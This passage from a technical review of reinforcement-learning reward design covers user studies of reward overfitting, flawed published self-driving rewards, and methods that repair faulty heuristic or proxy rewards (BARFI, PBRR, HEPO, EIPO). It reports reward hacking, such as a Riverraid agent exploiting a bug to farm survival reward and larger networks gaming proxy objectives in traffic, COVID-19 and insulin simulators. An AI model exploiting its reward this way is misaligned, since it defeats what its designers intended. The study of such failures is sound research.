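But the low correlations probably overstate the problem. The ranking uses task return during training, so a reward that leads to a good policy slowly ranks lower. Changing the discount factor changes the agent's objective as well as the learner. Chance differences between runs also push τ towards zero, even when the true rankings agree. With ten runs per reward, these differences can still be large. One reward averaged about 232,000 with DDQN over its first ten runs but only about 139,000 over thirty new ones. With A2C, the same reward's average rose from about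 100 to about 15,000. The gap between the algorithms was still large, but had shrunk by almost half.

Some rewards carried over well to other settings. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave 0.5 whenever the agent was fed and −0.05 whenever it was hungry. This is the task reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. Since every episode has 200 steps, it ranks policies exactly as the task reward does. In 1,000 repeated runs, it did slightly better than the original winner at a discount factor of 0.5 and clearly better than the original winner at 0.8. At the higher learning rate, however, another reward beat it by about 77,000 to 54,000. Among the 107 rewards participants wrote, the plain task reward was the best for both PPO and A2C.

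In this game, a designer could often have done well by adding no hints. That doesn't carry over to the cabinet task, where an untrained arm may never earn any task reward. But the result in the game suggests that designers should try the task reward alone before adding to it, a view few of the participants shared.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the participants' final choices. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. A participant counted as having overfitted if a discarded reward beat the final one with at least one algorithm, by the equivalent of 4 extra fed steps per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, a discarded reward scored about 138,000 with DDQN, compared with about 1,000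 for the final one.

The test counts overfitting loosely, because the final reward could lose to any of several discarded rewards under any of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms, the share counted as overfitting fell to 46% (11 of 24). Neither measure shows whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings. Some participants may have picked a worse reward after a lucky training run, rather than tuning their reward to one learner.

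A reward that fails with one algorithm isn't necessarily badly written. Booth and colleagues warn that overfitting a reward to one algorithm makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because it favors the algorithm the designer used. Comparisons between designers have the same weakness. If an expert has spent months tuning a reward with PPO and a student writes one in an afternoon, some of the expert's lead under PPO may come from the tuning and might disappear under another algorithm.

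### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and the people designing rewards for it had an hour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards that researchers had considered good enough to publish. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten, arbitrarily by their own account, for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

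Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to the rewards. In the journal version (2023), they treat failure on any of the first five as a definite problem and failure on the last three as a warning.

| Check | A reward fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | it rewards a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of the 8 among them in the closer study, none offered a guarantee |
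| Preference order | it scores a drive higher than one that people agree is better | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | it makes driving worthwhile at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | it encourages bad behaviour that appears in training | one mild case, a car that kept to the centre of a race track |
| Missing attributes | it leaves out an outcome that matters | no count |
| Redundant attributes | it counts the same outcome twice | no count |
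| Trial and error | the designer tuned it to improve the agent's performance | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits details such as the discount factor or when episodes end | 9 of 10 |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nobody would prefer the crash, but it scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison.

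One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It deducts up to 2 points each for driving onto the pavement or into the opposite lane, but only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for progress and 3 for speed and loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. The parked car earns 0, and a car that arrives safely earns 1,003.

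Under this reward, a perfect driver would still arrive safely, since 1,003 is more than 501. A crash also ends the episode, so the car loses the points for the rest of the route. That loss is about 500 points halfway along, enough to deter a crash, but only 10 points ten metres from the destination. The reward therefore gives a car little reason to avoid crashing near the end of a trip, and it gives a bad driver no reason to stay parked.

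The risk check asks how often a car could crash before staying put would score better. One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 per step. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing earns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. If p is the probability of success, trying to cross and waiting are equally good when

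0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

so p is about 0.83, which is roughly one crash in six attempts. The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues put that at around 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

By the same arithmetic, the CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate. A penalty that large might teach a car early in training never to move, so designers have a practical reason to set it too low. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or that the designer can gradually raise the penalty to its proper value as the car improves.

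These calculations depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply. The papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research prototypes, so the failure rates are weak evidence about commercial self-driving cars. Still, the CARLA result would hold even if the assumed numbers changed a lot, and a few minutes of addition would have been enough to find it.

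All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues don't report how long that took, and Booth and colleagues didn't ask about it in their survey. Both studies document a common practice, but neither can show how much expert time a better method would save.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a heuristic reward that the designer keeps separate from the task reward, and for correcting the task reward when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's view of what the task is. They object that driving researchers rarely keep the two rewards apart. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping identified which terms were goals and which were hints. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar separation, with one reward to define the problem and another that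 the designer tunes like any other algorithm setting.

For driving, this separation requires someone to write the task reward first, and Knox and colleagues found even the part that rewards progress difficult. If it uses the fraction of the route covered, an obvious choice, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

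## Experiments with deliberately damaged rewards

Observing designers shows which mistakes they make but not how much each mistake reduces an agent's performance. To find out, some researchers add a known fault to a reward, train an agent on it and measure how much task return the agent loses. Some of these experiments put the fault only in the heuristic reward, while others put it in the task reward, which defines success.

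### Learning how far to trust a hint

A single reward weight λ applies to the whole heuristic reward, good parts and bad parts alike. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, replaced it with a function that can give every state and action its own weight. The agent trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is the heuristic reward and z is the weight, which starts at 1. An inner loop trains the policy on r̃. An outer loop then adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. This is a small version of the optimal reward problem, in which the search covers only rewards of the form r + zf.

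The outer loop must estimate how a small change in z would change the trained policy, because retraining for every change would take far too long. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. One feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, so its actions can depend on them directly. Another differentiates through the latest policy update, and the third carries that derivative through all the earlier updates too. As a result, the weight on the hint goes up if the actions it encourages earn more task reward than usual, and down if they earn less.

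The main tests used cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful heuristic reward gave 0.1 for pushing towards the side where the pole was leaning. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, PPO levelled off at about 170 steps without the heuristic reward and reached almost 200 with it.

Hu and colleagues then reversed the hint, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it reduced the lean. Adding this directly to the task reward kept performance low throughout training, and so did converting the hint into a potential. In the version with continuous pushes, one of the three learned-weight methods recovered to about 130 steps and the other two to about 180, close to PPO's result without the hint. With fixed pushes, those two beat PPO.

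They could do so because the weights became negative. A weight of −1 turns a penalty of 0.1 for a good push into a reward of 0.1, so a perfectly reversed hint is as informative as a correct one. A random hint contains no useful information to recover. When Hu and colleagues drew the heuristic rewards at random between −1 and 1, all three methods reached 150 steps with fixed pushes, 20 fewer than PPO alone.

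For the reversed hint, a single learned weight worked better and faster than state-by-state weights because the same correction applied everywhere. The state-by-state weights did better when the hint was right for a pole leaning right and reversed for a pole leaning left. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that the method needs a useful shaping reward to start from. The cartpole results suggest that the hint only needs to be informative, even if it is wrong.

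A test on five simulated robots used a hint that rewarded low motor torque, which conflicted with the task because low torque tends to hold a robot back. On the one-legged Hopper, two of the methods first reduced the torque, then raised it again, and ended far ahead of simply adding the hint to the task reward. Hu and colleagues concede that their scores may fall short of the best published ones because the hint made the tasks harder, so the methods may not have fully overcome its effect.

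Two-level weighting has a more serious limit on tasks like the cabinet, because the outer loop learns only from differences in task return. In cartpole, every fall provides such differences, since with discounting an early fall lowers the return more than a late one. If a robot arm has never opened the door, every run has a task return of 0, so the outer loop has no basis for changing the weights from 1. At those weights, hovering scores higher than opening the door. The method can correct a misleading hint only after some runs have succeeded.

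### The price of a safeguard

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proposed a related method, BARFI, for practitioners who may not be experts. (This is a different team from the one behind the regret bound in the theory section.) BARFI multiplies the task reward and the heuristic reward by learned weights that depend on the state, and adds a learned term of its own. It also learns the discount factor that the inner loop uses. The outer loop maximises

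J(trained policy) − c · γ_inner

where c is a constant. The penalty on the discount factor is there because an agent that ignores the hint may still reach the best J eventually, so J alone gives no reason to keep a useful hint. With a low discount factor, the agent can do well only if the reward indicates quickly which actions are good. HuRL shortens the horizon for a similar reason.

BARFI also has its own way of predicting how the policy will respond. It runs the inner loop until the policy roughly stops changing, which means that the average update Δ(θ, φ) is zero, where θ are the policy's parameters and φ the reward's. After a small change in φ and further training, the update must be zero again, so

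(∂Δ/∂θ)(dθ/dφ) + ∂Δ/∂φ = 0

Solving this for dθ/dφ gives the shift in the policy without requiring a record of every step that led to it. The exact solution requires inverting a very large matrix, so BARFI approximates the inverse.

For cartpole, Gupta and colleagues took a hand-tuned controller that solves the task and gave the agent +5 for copying its action and −1 for any other action. The damaged version reversed both signs. In MountainCar, where a car must reach the top of a hill, the good hint rewarded pushing in the direction of motion and the flawed one rewarded speed in either direction. The table shows the average task scores, out of 500 for cartpole and 1 for MountainCar.

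| Heuristic reward | Simple sum | Potential-based shaping | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, copy the good controller | 499 | 9 | 487 |
| Cartpole, reversed | 9 | 500 | 476 |
| MountainCar, push with the motion | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Reversing the signs lowered the simple sum's score by 490 points and BARFI's by about 12, which is within the reported uncertainty. When the hint was good, BARFI scored about 12 points below the simple sum, a small loss compared with the protection it gave against a bad hint.

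The cancellation described in the theory section explains the strange cartpole scores in the potential-based column. Gupta and colleagues let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. From any step onwards, the bonuses then add up to minus the potential of the current action, so an action's return falls by 5 if it matches the good controller's choice and rises by 1 if it doesn't. This reversed the hint the bonuses were meant to give. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone, so these two scores aren't evidence against it.

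The MountainCar speed hint depends only on the state, but potential-based shaping still scored zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, a state potential leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. If the agent never reaches the top, even a good hint used this way gives it no direction on average.

Two more faults resemble mistakes from earlier sections. In a gridworld with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, the agent also got 50 every time it entered the centre, so three visits gave more reward than finishing. BARFI learned to penalise the centre. In HalfCheetah, Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the penalty on motor effort. The standard algorithms stopped making progress, while BARFI still learned to run. But BARFI's measure of success here includes only forward movement, so it can shrink the penalty even if the owner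 cares about motor wear.

These methods also take some skill to run. For the gridworld, Gupta and colleagues list 14 settings for BARFI and 4 for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm it builds on. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two-level problem is well defined only if the inner loop has one best policy, or if all its best policies earn the same task return. In the cabinet example, hovering and opening the door tie at a weight of exactly 1/70, so that weight has no definite score.

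*UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) computes the hint instead of relying on a human to supply it. Once an agent has stopped improving, the method infers the reward for which the agent's behaviour would have been optimal. The hint is the difference between that reward and the task reward, and an outer loop learns how strongly to apply it in each state. This avoids mistakes in a designer's heuristics, but depends even more on the task reward being correct.

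### Flaws in the objective itself

Pan and colleagues removed that assumption. They trained agents on a flawed proxy alone and used the true reward only to score the results. They built nine proxies across four simulators, covering traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid.

Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. In an ontological fault, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to stand for a goal, such as average speed for short commutes. In a scope fault, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator.

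| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt drop |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty on illness | Misweighting | No drop |
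| COVID-19 | No political cost | Ontological | Abrupt drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No drop |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Gradual drop |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies did damage, compared with three of the four ontological ones. That fits the idea that choosing what to measure matters more than tuning the weights, but nine hand-picked cases aren't enough to establish it. The table also covers only changes in network size. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

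They call the abrupt drops phase transitions because behaviour changes qualitatively at a certain network size. In the COVID-19 simulator, small networks waited for infections to rise before tightening restrictions. Larger ones tightened them early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy reward but worse than the small networks' policy on the true reward, because the government was imposing strict rules when the public could see little reason for them.

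Making agents more capable was sometimes harmless. In Riverraid, one proxy reward penalized shooting and rewarded the plane for surviving. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points in the real game. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the survival reward kept accumulating.

Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward on sample runs may not reveal in advance that the true reward will drop abruptly. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two over 30 runs per policy and usually found it positive, even in several cases where the true reward later fell. Scoring a few runs by hand, an easy check that few practitioners use, therefore works only if the designer thinks to include a run that exploits the proxy.

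In the insulin experiments, which reward is the mistake depends on whose goal counts, and training can't settle that. Pan and colleagues took the side of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so the true reward was low cost and the proxy was low health risk. At their prices, an emergency room visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the same simulator, but with health as the true goal and cost as the faulty proxy.

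### Finding and repairing a faulty objective

Detecting a problematic policy without the true reward requires another source of information. Pan and colleagues used a trusted policy, a modest one whose behaviour people had checked, and flagged any new policy whose choices of action differed too much from it. This method can also flag a policy that differs because it is unusually good. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 89% in a traffic bottleneck and 45% in the COVID-19 simulator. Another scored 88% for COVID-19 but 57% on one of the merging tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the exact percentages mean little, but no detector was reliable on every task.

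Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked for more information and got further. Their method, PBRR, trains a policy on the faulty reward, pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, and asks which run in each pair is better. It then learns a correction g and trains again on

corrected reward = proxy + g

If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the ranking can be fixed by raising the reward of the better run or lowering that of the worse one. PBRR favors lowering it, on the reasoning that most exploits come from rewards that are too high somewhere. It is also designed to leave the proxy unchanged wherever it already agrees with the answers.

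PBRR was tested on the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin simulators and on a small gridworld. After the first round of questions, no competing method beat it in any of the four, and it ended up outperforming the reference policy in all of them. It also did better than a method that needs no new answers from the evaluator, which trains on the proxy reward while keeping the learned policy close to the reference policy. The reference policy could be poor, even random, because it was used only to give the evaluator something to compare.

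Like PBRR, HEPO compares a trained policy with a reference, but it does so using the task reward. PBRR can repair an error in the objective because it uses a person's preferences instead. In these experiments, however, a program stood in for the person and generated preferences from the true reward, with some noise. Each result averages only three training runs, and in the insulin simulator, training longer with the repaired reward eventually led to worse performance. Still, PBRR relies on people recognising the better of two runs, which is easier than writing the right formula.

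### Random rewards that raised maths scores

One set of experiments seems to suggest that the reward hardly matters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied language models that train on maths problems. The model writes out a solution, and a program gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This set-up has no heuristic reward, so they damaged the task reward.

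Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, began with 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. After 300 training steps, it had gained:

| The model earned 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer it had most often given in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

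Models from the Llama and OLMo families, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. The 2025 AIME, a maths competition, is a stronger test of progress because it was held after the models' training data ended. On that test, correct rewards improved Qwen's score clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suspected that training was bringing out an ability the model already had. Before training, Qwen wrote 65% of its solutions as computer code, which it couldn't run, and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Every spurious reward raised the share of code to around 90% or higher. But if both success rates had stayed the same, a 90% share would have raised the overall score by only about 8 points, to 58%, whereas random rewards raised it by 21. The rest of the gain must have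 come from something else, possibly an improvement in the solutions.

A random reward has a consistent effect even though it carries no information about the answers. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping in the training algorithm, a relative of PPO. Without clipping, the random updates would cancel out on average. Clipping biases them in a way that can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

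*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, lists two rival explanations. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorised answers. The other is that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to contamination. The evidence for this is that the clipping effect is too small to act as a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping instead mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

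Memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains from damaged rewards. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the prompts were random strings of text with an instruction to solve the maths problem, and the rewards were set by coin toss. One partly trained OLMo model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. The outcome was very different without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have called up a skill the model already had.

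Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, and Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could raise Qwen's initial score. Random rewards would not help a robot arm that starts from random movements, because it has no door-opening skill for them to bring out.

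### Which faults can be repaired, and with what

Across these experiments, recovery depended less on how bad the fault looked than on what else the training method could consult.

| Fault | Extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed hint | Task return that varies between runs | Mostly recovered, sometimes better than no hint |
| Hint reversed in some states only | The same | Improved by weights that vary with the state |
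| Random hint | The same | Below training with no hint |
| Penalty four times too heavy | The same | Learning resumed |
| Faulty objective | None | Sometimes harmless, sometimes an abrupt failure |
| Faulty objective | A trusted policy | Unreliable warnings |
| Faulty objective | Comparisons of runs by the true goal | Repaired in simulation |

A fully reversed hint is the most dramatic fault in the table but among the easiest to fix, while an omission is much harder. If a designer forgets to reward gripping the handle, the heuristic reward for gripping is zero, and it stays zero whatever learned weight multiplies it. BARFI's additional learned term could in principle supply the missing reward, but the missing step would have to be learned from task return, which is the problem the hint was meant to solve.

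Researchers also tend to introduce a single, isolated fault into a simple heuristic reward. Some of these faults resemble real mistakes, such as the backwards distance terms in two of the students' cabinet rewards. But the other terms in those rewards weren't necessarily reversed, and flipping the sign of the whole sum to correct one term would reverse the correct ones. Hu and colleagues' method can learn a separate weight for each term if the designer supplies the terms separately, though their experiments used only one heuristic reward at a time. A person's reward may combine a reversed term with a forgotten stage and a badly scaled bonus, and measuring the effect of each fault alone doesn't show how much they would reduce performance together.

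## Training that must beat the heuristic policy

BARFI and similar methods repair a heuristic reward by learning new weights for it. HEPO leaves the heuristic reward unchanged and trains a second policy on that reward alone. The main policy must do at least as well on the task as this second policy. Lee and colleagues presented HEPO at NeurIPS 2024 and revised the paper in July 2025.

### A floor under the task return

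HEPO looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is the heuristic policy. The inequality is the policy improvement constraint.

PPO has no way to enforce a constraint like this, so HEPO converts it into a price, using a standard device called a Lagrangian:

L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − J(π_H)), with α ≥ 0

Training adjusts π to increase L and α to decrease it. If π earns less task return than π_H, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the shortfall reduces L by more. If π earns more, α falls, but never below zero.

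For a fixed α, the term J(π_H) doesn't depend on π, so the main policy only has to maximise (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays

(1 + α) r(s, a) + h(s, a)

with r the task reward and h the heuristic reward. Dividing by 1 + α gives the familiar weighted sum J + λH, with λ = 1/(1 + α). HEPO therefore optimises the same kind of objective as a practitioner who tunes λ by hand, except that the weight changes during training in response to how the two policies compare. In the simplified cabinet task, where opening the door beats hovering only if λ is below 1/70, α would have to rise above 69.

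### How α changes

After each batch of runs, HEPO updates α by

α ← α − η(J(π) − J(π_H))

where η is the step size. Lee and colleagues start α at 0 and set η to 0.01.

Suppose a successful run earns a total reward of 1, the heuristic policy succeeds in 30% of runs and the main policy in 10%. The difference is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so α rises by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the weight on the task reward goes from 1 to 1.002. If the difference stayed the same, α would take 34,500 updates to reach 69.

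The actual algorithm estimates the difference from advantages. For each step of a run by the main policy, it measures the advantage against a forecast of the heuristic policy's task return. In the discounted sum of these advantages over the run, the forecasts for the states in between cancel, like the bonuses in potential-based shaping, leaving the run's task return minus the heuristic policy's forecast return from the same starting state. HEPO also scores the heuristic policy's runs against a forecast for the main policy, and averages the two estimates so that every run contributes.

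These estimates were unstable, so the implementation takes the median of the last eight and passes it to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales its steps. When successive estimates have the same sign and similar size, Adam moves α by roughly η, however small the estimates are. The step in the example would then be about 0.01 instead of 0.002, and α would need about 6,900 updates to reach 69. The FrankaCabinet task trains for only 1,500 iterations, so with one update per iteration α would reach about 15.

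The real task is probably more forgiving than the simplified one, because its code gives the task reward on every step that the drawer is far enough open. One success can therefore bring a total reward far above 1, so a much smaller α may be enough.

### Two policies and one batch of data

HEPO trains π_H and the main policy together, which avoids the extra data that training π_H first would require. Each policy collects half of the runs in a batch, and both learn from all of them, so HEPO uses no more simulated experience than ordinary PPO.

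Sharing data can help the main policy even if α hardly changes. If the heuristic policy succeeds in 30% of runs and the main policy in 10%, and each collects half of a 1,000-run batch, the batch contains 200 successes, 150 of them from the heuristic policy. If the main policy had collected the whole batch, it would have contained 100.

PPO's clipping also affects what each policy learns from the other. Suppose the heuristic policy pulled the handle in a state where it had a 50% chance of doing so and the main policy has a 10% chance. The ratio of the main policy's probability to the heuristic policy's is 0.2. If pulling worked out well, PPO can keep raising the main policy's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. If it worked out badly, the example doesn't affect the update, because the ratio is already below the lower limit of 0.8. The heuristic policy's runs therefore act partly like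 demonstrations, because the main policy can learn good actions it rarely tries but isn't pushed further away from bad ones it already avoids.

HEPO takes extra memory and computation because it keeps two policies and four forecasts, one of task return and one of heuristic return for each policy. Lee and colleagues note that this could be a problem for large language models, where even one policy takes up a lot of memory.

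### When the heuristic policy fails too

The constraint compares the main policy with the heuristic policy, so it is easy to satisfy when the heuristic policy is poor. If the arm hovers under both policies and never opens the door, J(π) and J(π_H) are both 0. The constraint then holds with equality, and because the difference in the update is 0, α keeps its initial value. The main policy keeps maximising J + H, under which hovering scores 90 and opening the door scores 21, so HEPO does not prevent the hovering. This is a deduction from the formulas, not an experimental result, but the failure it describes is one of the most common fears about a badly written reward.

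Partial success by the heuristic policy helps less than one might expect. If a policy opens the door in a fraction p of runs and hovers in the rest, its total in the simplified task is

p(1 + 20) + (1 − p)90 = 90 − 69p

This total falls as p rises, so if the heuristic policy opens the door in 30% of runs, the best solution to HEPO's problem is to open it in exactly 30% and hover in the rest. The rate the main policy has to match will also fall as the heuristic policy improves, because a heuristic policy that opens the door that often isn't yet very good at earning heuristic reward and will learn to hover more.

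Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the task. The cabinet arithmetic gives one reason and also suggests when HEPO should work well. A policy trained on a heuristic reward with badly scaled terms may still succeed often, and HEPO can build on those successes. But if the heuristic reward is highest for something other than the task, HEPO only has to beat a success rate near zero.

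### EIPO and the task-only reference

The idea of training under this constraint came from work on exploration. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studied bonuses that an agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in video games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but in easier games the agent can keep exploring when it should be scoring. The bonus is in effect a heuristic reward that a program computes, and it has the same weighting problem.

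Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy for the task. Since nobody knows how much that policy earns, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the reference. This reference has a theoretical advantage over HEPO's, because if it is the best policy for the task, any policy that earns as much is also the best.

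EIPO alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy, which is trained on both rewards, collects the data and the task-only policy improves. In the other, the two policies swap roles. Training switches stages when the objective stops improving, and α changes only at the end of a stage that trains the mixed policy.

In a small navigation task, Chen and colleagues put a goal at the top of a map and dots at random positions along a corridor at the bottom. The changing dots kept producing novelty bonuses and distracted an agent trained on the plain sum of rewards. Under EIPO, α fell for about the first half-million steps, giving exploration more weight, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

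Chen and colleagues then compared methods on 61 Atari games. Adding the exploration bonus in the usual way had a 49% probability of beating training on the task reward alone, which is no better than chance. EIPO had a 65% probability. A method that kept the two policies similar without imposing the constraint did no better than a well-normalised sum of the two rewards. On a smaller set of games, they also searched for a good fixed weight for each game, and EIPO still did better. They attribute this to the right weight changing as the agent learns, which no fixed weight can match.

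Chen and colleagues suggested that EIPO might suit other kinds of reward shaping. For robots with binary task rewards, however, the task-only policy is a weak reference. If an arm trained only on the task reward never learns to open the cabinet, it earns 0, and every policy does at least that well. HEPO's main change is to use the heuristic policy as the reference, which assumes that the designer's reward produces at least some success. HEPO also drops EIPO's alternating stages.

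### Twenty-nine simulated robot tasks

The main test covered nine tasks from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which a pair of simulated hands performs tasks such as catching objects, opening doors and lifting pots. Each method was run five times per task with different random seeds. Both benchmarks come with a carefully engineered heuristic reward for each task. For manipulation, the task reward was usually 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For most of the walking and flying robots, it measured progress towards a destination.

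Scores on such different tasks need a common scale. Lee and colleagues define the normalised return of a method X as

(J_X − J_random)/(J_H-only − J_random)

where "H-only" means PPO trained on the heuristic reward alone. A random policy scores 0 and heuristic-only training scores 1. If a random policy moves a robot 5 metres, heuristic-only training 25 and method X 29, then X scores 24/20 = 1.2. A score of 2 on the cabinet task doesn't have to mean twice as many successes, because the task reward accumulates while the drawer is open and a faster arm earns more of it.

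They summarise the scores in two ways. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the 145 runs (29 tasks with five seeds each) and averages the remaining 73 or so. This stops a few extreme scores from dominating, but a method could score zero on seven tasks without any of those zeros entering the average. The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of heuristic-only training on the same task, by any margin. A value above 50% favours X, though X may have many small wins and a few large losses.

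| Method | What it trains on | Interquartile mean | Probability of beating heuristic-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | J | 0.17 | 17% |
| Heuristic-only | H | 0.98 | 50% (by definition) |
| Weighted sum | J + λH, with λ = 1 | 0.84 | about 40% |
| Potential-based shaping | J plus differences in the heuristic reward | 0.02 | about 13% |
| HuRL | J plus a heuristic reward that fades | 0.70 | just under 30% |
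| EIPO | J + H, with the task-only policy as reference | 0.27 | 29% |
| HEPO | J + H, with the heuristic policy as reference | 1.13 | 62% |

HEPO was the only method to beat heuristic-only training, and the 95% confidence interval for its probability of improvement stays above 50%. The margin is modest, though, with the interquartile mean rising by about 15%. On a typical task, a heuristic-only run matches or beats a HEPO run nearly 40% of the time.

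HEPO could still have met its own constraint most of the time, because the constraint compares the main policy with a different heuristic policy from the one in the table. The heuristic policy in the constraint trains alongside the main policy and learns partly from the main policy's runs, while the one in the table comes from a separate PPO run that collected all its own data.

The heuristic rewards in this test were also unusually good, because many of them already include the task reward. For the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid, the printed code computes the heuristic reward as progress, plus bonuses for staying alive, upright and pointed the right way, minus various penalties for motor use. Progress is also the entire task reward, so training on the heuristic reward H alone already mixes task and hints, and adding the task reward J counts progress twice. Several of the manipulation rewards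 include a bonus for success. A non-expert might leave out the goal altogether, so the benchmark measures what HEPO adds to an expert's reward but not how much it helps with a poor one. The experiment with graduate students addresses that question more directly.

### How fair the comparison was

The near-zero score for potential-based shaping looks damning, but it depends on how Lee and colleagues turned each heuristic reward into a potential. They used the reward itself, so that the agent received

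r_t + γh_{t+1} − h_t

A good potential estimates the task return still to come from a state. A heuristic reward measures how well the agent is doing at one moment. It often includes penalties on the current action, which a potential can't include under Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem.

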